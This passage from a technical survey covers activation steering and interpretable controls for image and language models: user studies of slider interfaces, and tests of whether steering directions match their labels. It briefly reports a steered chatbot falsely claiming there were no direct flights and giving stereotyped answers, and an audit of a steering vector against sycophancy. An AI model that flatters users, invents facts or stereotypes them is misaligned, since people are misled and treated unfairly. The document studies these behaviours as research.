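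At step 6 of 28, DAO answered 67% of such questions correctly on new pictures. A vision-language model given the denoiser's estimate of the picture at the same step got 44%, and DAO without activations got 36% by guessing. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little at later steps, while those about texture, clothing and colour improved a lot. This fits the order that Tinaz and colleagues found by editing, though a wrong answer may mean only that DAO failed to read information that was already in the activations.

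To steer, the user writes questions with a desired answer and an undesired one. For a pencil sketch, one question asks what medium the image is made in, with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one. Training then adjusts a LoRA on the denoiser until DAO prefers the desired answers. For each question, the loss is

softplus(−(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)), with softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the desired and undesired answers. If ℓ⁺ is −2 and ℓ⁻ is −0.5, DAO prefers "Photography" and the loss is about 1.70. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to 0.20. A second term keeps DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is and where it stands, close to those for the original picture.

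The resulting weights have an adjustable scale, like a concept slider, but they are trained using DAO's readings of the activations instead of opposite prompts. Training one attribute took about 18 minutes on a single A100 graphics card, but training DAO itself took around nine days. Each DAO also works well only near the timestep it was trained on. The approach makes sense for someone who needs many sliders for one model.

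DAO can also suggest which parts of the denoiser to change. Yamamoto and colleagues used it to rank 1,375 components by their influence on an attribute, then replaced the outputs of the top ones with those from a picture with a different value, such as a blue door instead of a red one. Replacing the top four components changed the attribute in 56% of tests, and replacing the top 32 changed it in 86%. Replacing 32 random components changed it in 13%.

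### Measuring an image control

A fair test compares two pictures made with the same prompt, starting noise and settings, one with the control and one without. If the noise also changed, the pictures would differ even without the control, so the tester couldn't tell which differences the control caused. The tester then measures how much the target changed and how much everything else changed.

What should stay the same depends on the edit. If the edit turns a dress red, the dress should keep its shape and folds, and everything outside it should stay the same. LPIPS can measure changes outside the dress. An edit that turns the whole picture into a watercolour changes every part of it, so the tester needs other checks, such as whether the people, their poses and the setting are still the same.

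Strength settings are not comparable between methods, and a control that replaces the whole scene can still get a perfect score on the target. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore compared DAO with concept sliders at equal overall change, measured with DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look. For each method and attribute, they tried several strengths and kept the most successful one whose average DreamSim distance stayed within a limit. This limit resembles the capability budget for language models, but it restricts visual change instead of lost accuracy.

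The test covered eight attributes, including watercolour, sepia, golden-hour light and rain, with 32 prompts for each. A model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether each picture showed the attribute. The third method in the table trains a LoRA as DAO does, but uses a vision-language model that takes the denoiser's estimate of the picture as input.

| DreamSim limit | DAO | Concept sliders | Vision-language model |
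|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 57% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 76% | 31% |

DAO's advantage was largest when the picture was allowed to change least. At the loosest limit, its average lead over concept sliders was only five percentage points on 256 pictures, which could be due to chance. Which method did better also depended on the attribute. At a limit of 0.4, concept sliders produced a watercolour every time and DAO 91% of the time, but DAO produced a pencil sketch 72% of the time and concept sliders 50%.

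Some details of the set-up may have favoured DAO. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for DAO but only four for concept sliders (1, 2, 4 and 8), so they would have missed a slider's best setting within the limit if it was 1.5 or 3. They also kept the sliders on from the first timestep, although starting later preserves more of the picture and might have helped most at the strictest limit. For all methods, they chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts they used for the final scores, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

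Edits with the same overall change can also have different side effects, because DreamSim compares whole pictures and counts the intended change along with the rest. Turning a picture into a pencil sketch makes it look quite different, so a strict limit on overall change may penalise a thorough sketch as much as a change of subject. Reporting the intended change, the overall change and a few specific side effects separately would be more informative.

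The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is another weak point because it also wrote the questions and answers that DAO learned from, so it might favour the same idea of what a pencil sketch looks like. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with it on more than 90% of DAO's answers, but that check covered how DAO reads activations, not the steered pictures. No person checked the ratings, and automatic scores can be misleading, as FID was for the "repair" slider. In a modest human check, people would see the paired pictures in random order and be asked which one has the attribute and what else differs.

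Even with perfect judges, these tests would cover only single edits toward targets the researchers chose. An illustrator might paint a feature onto a sleeve, dislike the result, try a neighbouring feature, and then change the light while keeping the sleeve. Edits that work separately may not combine well, and equal movements of a slider may not produce equal visible changes. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* invites the public to paint with features but reports no test of how well people do it. Such a test could have people match a picture or complete a commission, and compare feature painting with prompts and an ordinary image editor.

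## Designing the interface and testing it with users

Most studies of how people use steering controls involve text tools. Four of these tools, each tried by 12 to 19 people, cover the main design choices: what to show, how to label it, what range to allow, how users can preview and undo a change, and how to cope with delay. The tools also work in different ways, which raises the question of how much users gain from steering inside the model and how much from simply having a slider.

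### Showing the chatbot's guesses about its user

A control panel can show what a model has inferred as well as accept settings. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows its guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can correct a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

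The guesses come from linear probes on the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes were known, but no such collection was available, so the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations while playing users with assigned attributes. They dropped non-binary users after finding that the generated data and the resulting probes did not separate gender identity from sexual orientation.

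TalkTuner uses reading probes to display the attributes and control probes to change them. To train a reading probe, the software adds the beginning of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and records the activation at the last token of that phrase, where the model is about to name the attribute. To train a control probe, it records the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer the request. The training is otherwise the same.

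Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on both tasks. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once steered towards each of two contrasting values, such as male and female. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value.

| Attribute | Reading accuracy: reading probe / control probe | Steering success: reading probe / control probe |
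|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% / 96% | 90% / 100% |
| Gender | 94% / 91% | 80% / 93% |
| Education | 96% / 93% | 87% / 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% / 95% | 93% / 97% |

The control probes steered the model better than the reading probes, though they were slightly less accurate at reading user attributes. Across all four attributes, steering succeeded on 117 of 120 questions with the control probes and 105 with the reading probes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes benefited from being trained on activations from many different requests instead of one fixed sentence about the user. Linear probes in AxBench also detected concepts well but steered poorly, so a tool that both displays and changes a property may need one direction for displaying it and another for changing it.

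A control can have a high success rate in this test without being precise, because GPT-4 only had to tell two answers apart, and an exaggerated or false answer can make that easier. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The dashboard sits beside the chat and shows the most likely category for each attribute with a confidence percentage. All attributes start as "unknown". Users can change the confidence in a category with arrows, but only to 100% or 0%.

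Nineteen people tried the plain chatbot, a version with the dashboard, and a version with the dashboard and its controls. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, and eight participants were surprised that such guesses existed and were so accurate. However, a dashboard that always showed "adult" and "college and beyond" and picked gender at random would have scored about 83%, because every participant had a degree and probably all were between 18 and 64.

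Accuracy over all turns was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. There were only 8 men and 11 women, so chance may explain part of this gap, but a developer should still check accuracy separately for each group. One woman said she felt a little offended at not being understood.

Even a wrong guess about the user can help explain the model's answers. When one man received suggestions for dresses, the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. This explained the suggestions and gave him something to correct, which is probably the best argument for showing such guesses.

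Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, many by changing the settings to see what would happen. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set socioeconomic status to low. Three people got more detailed answers after setting gender to male. Some of this stereotyping may come from the steering, since steering by a fixed amount could affect the model more strongly than any ordinary conversation would. A user could check this by stating the same attribute in a prompt and comparing the answers.

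The dashboard sometimes raised and sometimes lowered participants' trust in the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of the chatbot's guesses about them, and finding stereotypes often reduced that trust. Lower trust is not a design failure if the user has found a real fault. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0).

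### Finding and naming the controls

TalkTuner's four attributes are fixed, but a writing tool may need different controls for every text, and users may not know which ones to ask for. Adobe Research describes the same difficulty with images: to think up useful sliders, people need to understand which attributes a model can produce and change. DimSteer avoids this by looking for differences among drafts the model has already written:

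1. The model writes 30 drafts for the user's prompt.
2. The software records the activations at layer 21 and averages them over each draft, which gives one vector per draft.
3. PCA finds the three directions along which these vectors vary most.
4. The second language model that labels each direction also decides which end has more of the property, and the software reverses the direction if necessary.
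5. If two labels share four letters in a row, the software keeps only the direction that explains more variation.

For a description of a night market, this produced sliders called "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere". For an urgent message about a system crash, it produced "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". For an announcement of a successful launch, it produced "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone", although most people would consider the first two kinds of tone. The duplicate check misses this overlap because it compares only spelling, which is also why it would treat "Sensory" and "Sensational" as duplicates.

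In an earlier evaluation that Mallavarapu and Gu cite, eight people listed 245 stylistic changes they might want across 20 prompts. About 73% of the discovered directions matched a listed change, but the directions covered only 44% of the listed changes. Users therefore need a way to add missing controls. In DimSteer, they can type the name of a control, and the software builds it by contrastive activation addition.

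Mallavarapu and Gu tested the tool with 16 people, who revised the same five drafts once with typed prompts and once with sliders. Participants' median agreement that the labels accurately described the changes was 5 out of 7. Their median agreement that sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral score of 4. Five participants added a control of their own.

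It is unclear whether searching the activations yields better controls than asking a language model to suggest some. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared DimSteer's labels with labels from GPT-5.6 Luna for the same prompts. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but found slightly fewer of its individual labels useful (81%, compared with 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna). More of DimSteer's labels were both useful and unexpected (29%, compared with 17%). Participants saw only the words and never moved the sliders, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the controls themselves work.

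Tools based on sparse autoencoders, by contrast, offer far too many controls. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes an interface built on Ember, a service Goodfire has since deprecated, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. User tests suggested that lay users would benefit most from creating personas for particular purposes, so the designers built the interface around that. They simplified the controls, made responses easy to compare and tried to spare users from starting with a blank page. The interface's code is open source, but reusing it would now require replacing Ember with another service.

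### Choosing the range

A slider should stay within a tested range of steering strengths. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) define a model's functional steering range as the strengths that do not seriously damage its text. They tested strengths from −30 to 30 in five models and found that the functional range varied by model. Participants in their user study saw a scale from −100 to 100, which the software converted to the functional range of the model in use. The displayed scale can therefore stay the same when a developer changes the model.

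DimSteer's sliders run from −1.5 to 1.5 and combine as follows:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · Σ αₖvₖ

where vₖ is the direction of slider k, scaled to length one, and αₖ is the slider's position. The formula multiplies each direction by the length of the current activation, so a slider's position is also its relative dose. At either end, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation. That is twice the highest dose, 0.75, that the OpenAI researchers tried with their features. Mallavarapu and Gu used a different model and chose the layer partly for fluency, so text at the ends may still be readable. But independent raters did not check it.

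Combining sliders strengthens the steering further. The three PCA directions are perpendicular, so moving two of those sliders to the end adds a vector 2.1 times as long as the activation, and moving all three adds one 2.6 times as long as the activation. A developer who has tested each slider separately should also limit their combined strength.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, describe a tool that needs no steering direction. In Malleable Prompting, the user selects a phrase in a prompt, such as "funny", and turns it into a slider. At each step, the software computes the probability of every possible next token with the phrase (p₁) and without it (p₀), then scales the difference:

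log p = log p₀ + λ · (log p₁ − log p₀)

This is classifier-free guidance with log-probabilities in place of noise predictions. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the model follows the prompt as written. If "funny" raises a token's probability from 1% to 2%, λ = 3 gives that token a weight of 1% × 2³ = 8%, before the software rescales all the weights to add up to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tried settings from −10 to 10 and had a model rate the results. The effect levelled off at about 3.3, and they thought users would find negative values hard to interpret, so the slider runs from 0 to 3. The neutral setting, 1, is only a third of the way along, so an interface should mark it.

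Even a well-chosen range takes some learning. One participant said that for a quality such as "professional" they had to test the maximum before they could interpret the positions in between. Training partly determines how evenly an image slider responds. *SliderEdit++* (2026), which adds sliders to instruction-based image editing, shows examples in which ordinary training produces abrupt jumps between neighbouring positions. Adding terms to the training objective that reward gradual change makes the transitions smoother.

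### Letting users set, calibrate or teach the level

Someone still has to choose a position within the range. Bo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing it in a chatbot that helps with everyday plans. They built steering directions for preferences such as budget versus luxury and touristy versus hipster, and tested the designs with 14 people.

In the first design, the user moves a slider. In the second, the user chooses between pairs of answers before the conversation begins. The first pair comes from strengths of −100 and 100, and the software moves the strength of the less preferred answer towards the other. If the user slightly prefers the answer at 100, the next pair might come from 0 and 100. If the user then slightly prefers the answer at 0, the next pair comes from 0 and 50, and if the user stops there, the software sets the strength to 25. Participants went through two or three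 rounds.

The third design learns the user's preference from the conversation. One program estimates how dissatisfied each message sounds, and another determines which way the user wants the answers to move. The software then adjusts the steering strength, by more if the user seems more dissatisfied, and displays the new value. For example, if the user complained that the suggested gifts were too expensive, the software would move the setting towards budget and might display "35% budget".

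Bo and colleagues compared the resulting settings with preferences that the participants had stated before the tasks.

| | Slider | Calibration | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in the stated direction | 86% | 86% | 57% |
| Average error, on a scale from −100 to 100 | 28 | 41 | 50 |
| Participants who rated it highest for future use | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The slider gave the most accurate settings and appealed to people who valued control, but two of the 14 set it opposite to their stated preference. They may have changed their minds, as many people did during the tasks, or they may have understood the scale differently. One participant worried that users and the AI would define a word such as "hipster" differently.

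Calibration helps with this problem because the user judges actual answers instead of a word. Participants were more satisfied with it than with typed prompts, and had a stronger expectation that the chatbot would remember their preferences. However, it requires set-up, which one participant said felt like doubling the effort.

Calibration also may not have worked as intended. The answers in calibrated conversations matched participants' stated preferences fairly well (a correlation of 0.59), but were almost unrelated to the steering strength (0.04). The match may have come mostly from the participants' own messages. One man's calibration came out strongly towards budget, at −75, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer options.

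Some participants found it more natural to have the system learn their settings because this required no extra step, but the learned settings went in the right direction only slightly more often than chance. A wrong guess could also make a participant feel judged. Several participants wanted to edit what the system had learned, which suggests combining the two approaches by having the software propose a level and show it on a slider that the user can move.

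Bo and colleagues also report that each participant's favourite steering design scored higher than typed prompts. This comparison is strongly biased towards steering, because it sets the best-rated of three designs for each person against a single alternative. Everyone also used the prompt-only chatbot first, before they were familiar with the tasks.

### Previewing, comparing and undoing

A preview should show an actual result, because a label such as "Dissonance" means little by itself. DimSteer puts short examples from both ends of the scale beside each slider. After a change, it can highlight the text it added, removed or altered, and users can reset a slider to zero with one click.

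When using the sliders, 13 of 16 participants turned on the highlighting at some point, and nine kept it on throughout. That makes sense because a formality slider redrafts the whole message and could change a date in the last sentence while the user is looking at the greeting. The same applies to painting features onto a picture, where the effects can spread beyond the painted area.

Malleable Prompting is also meant to show which control caused a change. When the user clicks on a phrase such as "funny", the tool marks in green the words that the phrase made more likely and in red those that it made less likely. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these marks predicted how a token's probability would change when they moved the slider. The predictions were right 81% of the time for marked tokens and 67% of the time for unmarked ones. Three of the 12 participants would have preferred to see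 effects on longer passages, because they judged tone by the text as a whole.

To let users undo changes, the tool keeps a branching graph of drafts and their settings. Moving a slider adds a draft to the same branch, while adding a control starts a new branch. Clicking on an old draft restores its text, prompt, and controls, so the user can continue from there. Participants rated the tool 6.6 out of 7 for comparing versions and rated an ordinary chat 3.1.

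### Coping with delay

DimSteer took about 15 seconds to produce each redraft, about 9 seconds to discover its controls, and about 19 seconds to create a control that the user had named. It ran a 4-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics card. A participant who moved a slider four or five times during a task could spend more than a minute waiting.

The software waits until the user has stopped moving a slider before it requests a new draft, which prevents a queue of unwanted drafts. It also saves drafts so that users don't have to wait again when they return to the same settings. Preparing every draft in advance would be impractical because three sliders with seven positions each have 343 combinations, which would take one card almost an hour and a half at 15 seconds per draft. A tool could still prepare drafts for a few likely positions while the user reads.

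In tests of *SliderEdit++*, using fewer generation steps made image editing much faster and hardly affected the quality of the sliders. A designer could therefore show a quick preview while the user is adjusting a slider, then generate the image with more steps once the user stops.

### Less effort without a clear preference

Despite the delays, DimSteer's participants worked faster with sliders than with typed prompts. The ratings in this table are medians on a seven-point scale.

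| | Typed prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |

All 16 people rated the sliders as less mentally demanding and less frustrating. Each revision took less time with the sliders, so people saved time overall even though they made slightly more revisions.

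Participants using sliders may have stopped sooner partly because they had fewer options to try. They had one to three ready-made controls and could add others by name, but Mallavarapu and Gu told them to rely on the sliders instead of prompts. Perceived success did not differ reliably between the two interfaces, but nobody independently rated the finished texts, so it is unclear whether the faster drafts were as good.

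The sliders also helped people discover what they wanted. Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt, although some had a similar idea in different words. One participant who wanted "more seriousness" recognised "Formality" as the right name for it. Another, who wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but could not think how to describe that, liked the "Dissonance" slider.

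Lower effort did not lead to a clear preference. Eleven participants preferred the slider interface overall and five preferred prompts, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts. For their own writing, eight preferred each. Those who preferred prompts liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both together. The full version of DimSteer offers both, but the study did not test that combination.

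### Does the benefit come from the slider or the steering?

The DimSteer study compared typed prompts with sliders that steer activations. The conditions differed in both what the user did and how the software changed the text, so the results cannot show which difference mattered more. Malleable Prompting is a useful comparison because its sliders do not change activations.

Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people to reproduce an email and an explanation, using the researchers' tool for one and an ordinary chat for the other. Each task had three target versions with different settings for qualities such as tone, audience and format. Participants had 15 minutes to match the versions one after another, without editing the text by hand. A concrete target makes the results easier to compare, because people given only a vague goal might accept the first decent draft.

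On average, the finished texts met 3.61 of the four requirements with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with the chat. Participants also felt more in control with Malleable Prompting, rating it 6.3 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the chat. Sliders accounted for 86% of all adjustments, although the tool also offered switches, menus and number settings. Most participants still preferred ordinary prompts for simple, well-defined tasks.

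A slider can therefore help people even if it doesn't steer activations. But the study doesn't show how much the slider itself helped, because the tool also suggested preferences, highlighted their effects and kept a graph of versions, all features the chat lacked.

The mechanism behind a slider seems to affect how well it works. In a separate automatic test, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a plain instruction such as "formality: 2/7". Raising the setting by one point raised the judged intensity by 0.61 points with their method and by 0.32 with the instruction. A perfectly calibrated slider would raise it by 1 point. Both methods start from the wording of the prompt, so the result does not show whether activation steering would do better.

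Other interfaces also show that a slider isn't tied to one mechanism. AdaptiveSliders (Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives users sliders for editing generated images. According to Zhang and colleagues, its controls are pretrained LoRA modules, as in concept sliders, so they change the model's weights. *Steering AI-Driven Personalization of Scientific Text for General Audiences* (Kim, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents TranSlider, which rewrites scientific text for readers according to their hobbies, location and education. Its slider sets how strongly to personalise the text.

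A fairer test would give people the same model, labels and slider, and change only what the slider does:

| Interface | What happens when the user makes a change |
|---|---|
| Typed prompt | The software sends the user's own words |
| Slider with a prompt | The software adds an instruction such as "formality: 5/7" |
| Slider with changed probabilities | The software scales the effect of the word "formal" |
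| Slider with activation steering | The software adds a steering direction |
| Placebo slider | The software redrafts the text with new random choices and no change in formality |

Comparing typed prompts with a prompt-based slider would show the value of the slider itself. Comparing that slider with one that uses activation steering would show what the internal mechanism adds. A placebo slider, which has no effect on the output, matters because every draft differs a little from the last, and users may credit the slider with these chance differences.

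Every condition should have the same delay, and the working sliders should have equally strong effects at their ends. Otherwise, one version could do better just because it is faster or more extreme. Participants should not know which slider they are using, and other people should rate the finished texts. If the prompt-based slider did as well as activation steering, a developer could offer the same experience with a closed model and would not need to find directions and layers.

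### How far the user studies generalise

The four studies together had only 61 participants, many of them young, well educated or used to AI. In the TalkTuner study, 16 of the 19 were students or researchers. Eleven of DimSteer's 16 users were under 25, and everyone who tested Malleable Prompting used language models for writing every day. People with less practice at prompting might gain more from sliders but might also trust their labels too readily.

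The sessions were also short, lasting at most an hour with Bo and colleagues' chatbots and about 90 minutes with Malleable Prompting, including questionnaires and interviews. Participants did not return after a month to show whether they still used the controls. The results therefore leave out much of the possible value of calibration, which takes effort at the start and should save effort later. Short sessions also give novelty a large influence, since playing with a new slider for an hour is more fun than depending on it at work.

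In August 2026, UX Tigers, a website about user experience, complained that academic research on the subject uses outdated AI models. The models in these studies were also small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Each study tested the same model with and without the new controls, so the comparison of interfaces is fair. But the advantage of sliders over prompts might shrink if participants could use a current commercial model.

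### A checklist for designers

1. Start with two or three controls, and keep a prompt box beside them for everything else.
2. To check a label, show people drafts from both ends of the slider and ask them to name the difference before they see the label.
3. If the tool displays guesses about its user, let the user correct or hide them, and check their accuracy for different groups.
4. Set the ends of each slider where the text or image still passes quality tests, then test several sliders together.
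5. Mark the neutral position and show an example from each end.
6. Let users edit any setting that the software has learned or calibrated.
7. Highlight what has changed, including changes the user did not ask for.
8. Save each result with its prompt and settings, so that undoing a change restores all three.
9. Wait for a slider to stop before generating, and show that a new version is on its way.
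10. Compare the tool with typed prompts and with the same slider driven by a prompt. Have outsiders rate the results, and ask participants to come back after a few weeks of real use.

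## Checking that a control does what its label says

A "formality" slider can be useful to a writer even if the model does not represent formality the way the label implies. Someone using the slider to learn about the model also has to consider that other directions may have the same effect, and that the slider's direction may act through a part of the model that ordinary text never activates.

### Several directions with one effect

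Suppose a model's later layers use a two-number activation (a, b) to compute a formality score of 2a + b for the next word. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the score by 2. Adding (0, 2) or (2, −2) has the same effect, even though (0, 2) is perpendicular to (1, 0), so a user who saw only the output could not tell which of the three had been added. But if a records how formal the text is and b records how long its words are, only (1, 0) would be correctly labeled "formality".

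Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. At small strengths, steering changes the token scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the example, J is (2, 1), and v₀ can be any multiple of (1, −2). Real models complicate this because J changes with the prompt. A vector that does nothing on one prompt may do something on the next, so testing varied prompts should rule out some of the alternatives.

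The experiments are less convincing than the argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared a mean-difference vector with a principal component for five traits in two models. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.32, yet classifiers gave the steered texts similar scores. The scores could also be similar because neither vector changed the text much. For sentiment in the Llama model, the cosine was −0.54, and it would be odd for two largely opposite vectors to have the same effect on sentiment if both worked. Braun's vectors are better evidence because they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

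### Directions that work by a side route

A direction can also succeed by using a connection that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network returns its input x, which reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is zero for every input. When the input is 1, adding (2, 2, 0) to the units changes them from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5.

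The network never connects h₁ to h₂, but the direction (1, 1, 0) still looks like a good control because it predicts the input perfectly through h₁ and changes the output through h₂. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term hidden pathway for a part like h₂, which is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour when someone intervenes.

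In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to find out how often interventions use them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. One task was changing whether the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". The researchers trained directions on the modified models. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

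Results were more reassuring in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for directions that the researchers had deliberately kept away from the genuine one. The check can miss a pathway in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. The risk seems greatest for trained directions, which only have to produce the right answer.

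A large effect doesn't remove this doubt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared trained directions with copying a whole activation from a second input, which transfers everything the model computed at that point. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, copying along one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

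effect of the part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

If the whole activation has an effect of 1 and the part along the trained direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. The direction has a larger effect than the whole because it leaves out the part that counteracts it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole activation's effect instead of rewarding larger effects, most of this excess disappeared. A trained steering vector that outperforms an averaged one may therefore be a better control without being better evidence about the model.

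### Four tests of a label

A developer can test a label in this order, from the easiest question to the most demanding:

1. **Does the direction or feature predict the concept on new data?** Collect texts or images that played no part in building the control, label them, and check whether its activity separates those with the concept from those without it. This tests only for information. TalkTuner's best probes for reading an attribute, for example, were not its best probes for changing it.
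2. **Does moving it change the concept?** Compare outputs at several strengths, in both directions. The three-unit network would pass this test and the previous one.
3. **Does it change the concept more than an equally disruptive random direction?** Any strong push changes the output somehow, and some of that change may happen to look like the concept.
4. **Does the label predict the effect before anyone runs the test?** Write down what should change and what should stay the same, then look at the outputs. Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature would have failed, since turning it up increased the bias score.

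Writing the prediction before seeing the result matters because people are good at explaining results afterwards. If a "formality" slider made a message longer, someone who hadn't written a prediction could decide that formal messages are naturally longer.

### Which steering claims survived an audit

Raj's experiments used norm-matched and shuffled controls to check that a vector's effect depended on its direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examine what such comparisons can prove. Two vectors of the same length may disturb a model by very different amounts, so they match vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For small pushes,

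κ ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv

where κ is the disturbance, c is the strength, and F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.2 for one direction and 0.05 for another, strengths of 1 and 2 both give a disturbance of 0.1. The software searches for the right strength on the unrelated prompts alone, so it can't tune a direction to do well on the behaviour.

In their main test, Luo and colleagues used a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The vector moved the difference between two answers' scores by 4.23 on average. They compared it with three kinds of direction, using 320 of each.

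| Comparison directions | Effect that 95% stayed below | Number with a larger effect than the real vector | Was the real vector reliably stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | Yes |
| Random, within the eight main components of the activations | 3.84 | 0 | Yes |
| Built from the same pairs with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | Not at the chosen threshold |

Random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and an evaluator who hadn't tested them would have attributed that share to the label. The failure against swapped labels is harder to interpret because all four directions that beat the real vector were close to being copies of it, with cosine similarities above 0.8. A random swap can leave many pairs pointing the same way, and about a quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector.

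The comparison also showed that a vector can point in a quite different direction from the real one and still have most of its effect. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of the effect, and those at 0.9 had 97%, so a wide range of directions would have made a decent slider. Direction still clearly mattered, since reversing the vector reversed the effect, to −3.90. Luo and colleagues measured this pattern for only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

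They then tested whether the label held for new facts. A vector that reduces sycophancy should improve the model's answers when the user is wrong without making them worse when the user is right. A vector that makes the model contradict people would also improve its answers when the user is wrong, and most tests of sycophancy would not distinguish the two.

| Claim | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
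|---|---|---|
| Moves answer scores the right way on 1,024 new claims | Yes | No |
| Makes more answers correct on those claims | No | No |
| Helps when the user is wrong without harm when the user is right, scored on answer options | Yes | No |
| The same, scored on continuations of the text | No | No |
| The same, with people rating the facts in open answers | No | Yes |

In all three cases that failed the answer-option or continuation test, steering raised the score when the user was wrong and lowered it when the user was right, as it would if it only made the model more likely to disagree. But when people rated DeepSeek's open answers, they found the correct fact 17 percentage points more often with steering when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. That test used only 64 facts and very short answers, and an automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human raters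 to resolve the discrepancy.

The audit is strict, but a vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed it in both models, against all three kinds of comparison direction. Allowing for a slight violation of the statistical assumptions would make even those passes uncertain. The label "continues in French" is also much easier to check than "less sycophantic".

### Labels drawn from activating images

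Visual features usually get their labels from the images that activate them most, but those images may share several properties. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe a feature whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The feature might respond to the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the bird's flight. When they turned the feature up and converted the changed activations back into a picture, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature responds to colour.

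The researchers studied vision encoders, which turn pictures into activations, and used a separate decoder to turn activations back into pictures. To compare explanations, they gave a model, GPT-5.6-Terra, one explanation and two similar new images and asked which image activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows accuracy for two encoders on a set of bird photographs.

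| Explanation | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written label based on the top images | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| Top images themselves | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| Top images and images with low activity | 73.0% | 67.9% |
| All of these images plus pictures of the feature turned down and up | 74.8% | 69.2% |

The written labels were not much better than guessing. Showing low-activity images helped more than showing the effect of the feature, which further supports showing examples from both ends of a slider. The two gave partly different information, though, and adding the effect improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of encoder and dataset.

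This benchmark tests how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity, not what the slider will do. Gu and colleagues came closer to testing the slider by measuring whether a feature's activity moved in the intended direction after they changed it. It did so 64.4% of the time for features of single image patches and 87.0% of the time for features of the whole image, which they steered by combining many patch features. Some failures may come from the decoder, but 64.4% is low for something that should be almost true by definition.

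### Different training runs, different features

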